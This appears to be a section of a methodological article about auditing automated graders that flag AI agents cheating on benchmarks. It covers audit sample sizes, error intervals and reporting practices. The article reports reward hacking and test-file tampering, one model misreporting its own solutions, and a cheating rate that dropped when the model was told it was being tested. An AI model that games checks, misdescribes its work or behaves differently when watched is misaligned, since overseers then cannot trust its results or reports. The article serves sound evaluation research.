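Checking the claim that Gemini 4 Neon cheats more often than GPT-6.2 Astra takes more reading. The grader flagged about ten of Neon's runs and one of Astra's, a difference that would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level if three of Neon's ten flags were wrong, or if Astra had cheated in two of the roughly 124 runs that the grader passed. Reviewers would therefore need to read Neon's ten flagged runs and all of Astra's passed runs, or 134 of the 250. They can skip Neon's passed runs, since any cheating there would widen the gap.

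Relabelling is unlikely to settle whether Claude Opus 5.5 cheats more than GPT-6.2 Astra, because the difference isn't statistically significant even if every label is right. If the true rates are 4.1% and 0.8%, Gray Swan would need about 340 runs per model, or 14 runs of each scenario instead of five, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would have to collect those runs before auditing the labels was worth the effort.

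#### Claims that a rate is below a limit

Developers often claim that a rate is below some limit L, and here missed cases matter most. Reviewers first read all the flagged outputs, which gives a confirmed rate c. They then read r of the passed outputs at random. If they find no missed cases, at most about 3/r of the passed outputs are positive, with 95% confidence. These make up a share 1 − p of the test, so the claim holds if

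r ≥ 3(1 − p) / (L − c).

Suppose a grader flags 30 of 1,000 outputs and the developer claims a true rate below 5%. If reviewers confirm 24 of the flags, c is 2.4%, and they need to read 112 passed outputs without finding a missed case to support the claim. If they find one, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the number rises to 177. The audit tests the claim only for those 1,000 outputs, and the usual sampling error applies when generalizing to others.

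#### Why not measure f for each model?

Small samples are too imprecise for measuring f separately for each model and comparing the results with the tipping point. Shen and colleagues turn audit counts into an interval by first assuming that every error rate is equally likely. With k false positives among m harmless outputs, f then follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + m − k) distribution. One false positive among 60 harmless outputs gives a 95% interval from 0.4% to 8.8%. Two models with the same count could easily differ in f by 3.3 points, enough to erase the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

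#### What reviewers should look at

Reviewers should see flagged and passed outputs in random order, without the grader's labels. If the outputs come from an agent, they also need to check what it did, because its own description may be wrong. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, the flags looked like false positives. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

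An audit also can't show whether a model behaves differently because it is being tested. In one of peralice's scenarios, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour.

### What a report should disclose

These tests would be unnecessary if evaluators published a few more numbers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* ends with a reporting checklist. Fiedler asks evaluators to state whether a rate is raw or corrected, and to name the correction method. He also asks them to give the size of the calibration set, justify any use of one set for several models, and explain which kinds of chance variation their error bars cover.

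The checklist then calls for s, specificity and J, with confidence intervals, plus the difference in J when models are compared. If J is low or differs clearly between models, Fiedler wants evaluators to weaken their claim rather than search for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

A grader can be stricter with one model than another even when J is the same for both, so evaluators should also publish the four counts of the two-by-two table for each model and explain how they chose the outputs for human review. Anyone can then use those counts to calculate s, f and J, or to apply a different correction.

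Current practice varies a good deal:

| Publication | What it gives readers | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 card, on deception | Precision and sensitivity, but not the size or make-up of the test data | Try a range of values for f |
| FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* | Error counts for five domains and miss rates for two models | Correct rates by domain and check s for one pair of models |
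| Lynch and colleagues | The grader's name, a warning about the error bars and every transcript | Relabel the runs themselves |

Lynch and colleagues state that their error bars don't account for the grader's mistakes and that 20 runs are too few to rank models by rate. They also warn that they tailored scenarios to some of the models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the right scenario for it.

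Benchmarks for cheating have begun to check one detection method against another. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a language-model grader, hidden software tests and a check for edited test files with human review. The grader did very well on clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into its tasks, so a program can detect when an agent takes one. Such a check should have a very low f, but it misses cheating that nobody planned for, so its rates are best read as minimums for cheating of all kinds.

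Evaluators can also show how much a result depends on what they count as misbehavior. *Incident-Arena* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Runs at 0.3 or above include questionable acts that mostly made no difference to the outcome, and those at 0.85 or above typically involve a deliberate strategy for passing the checks. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), an agent that tampers with the tests counts as cheating even if its answer is correct. The paper audits those cases separately, so readers who care only about wrong answers can count them differently.
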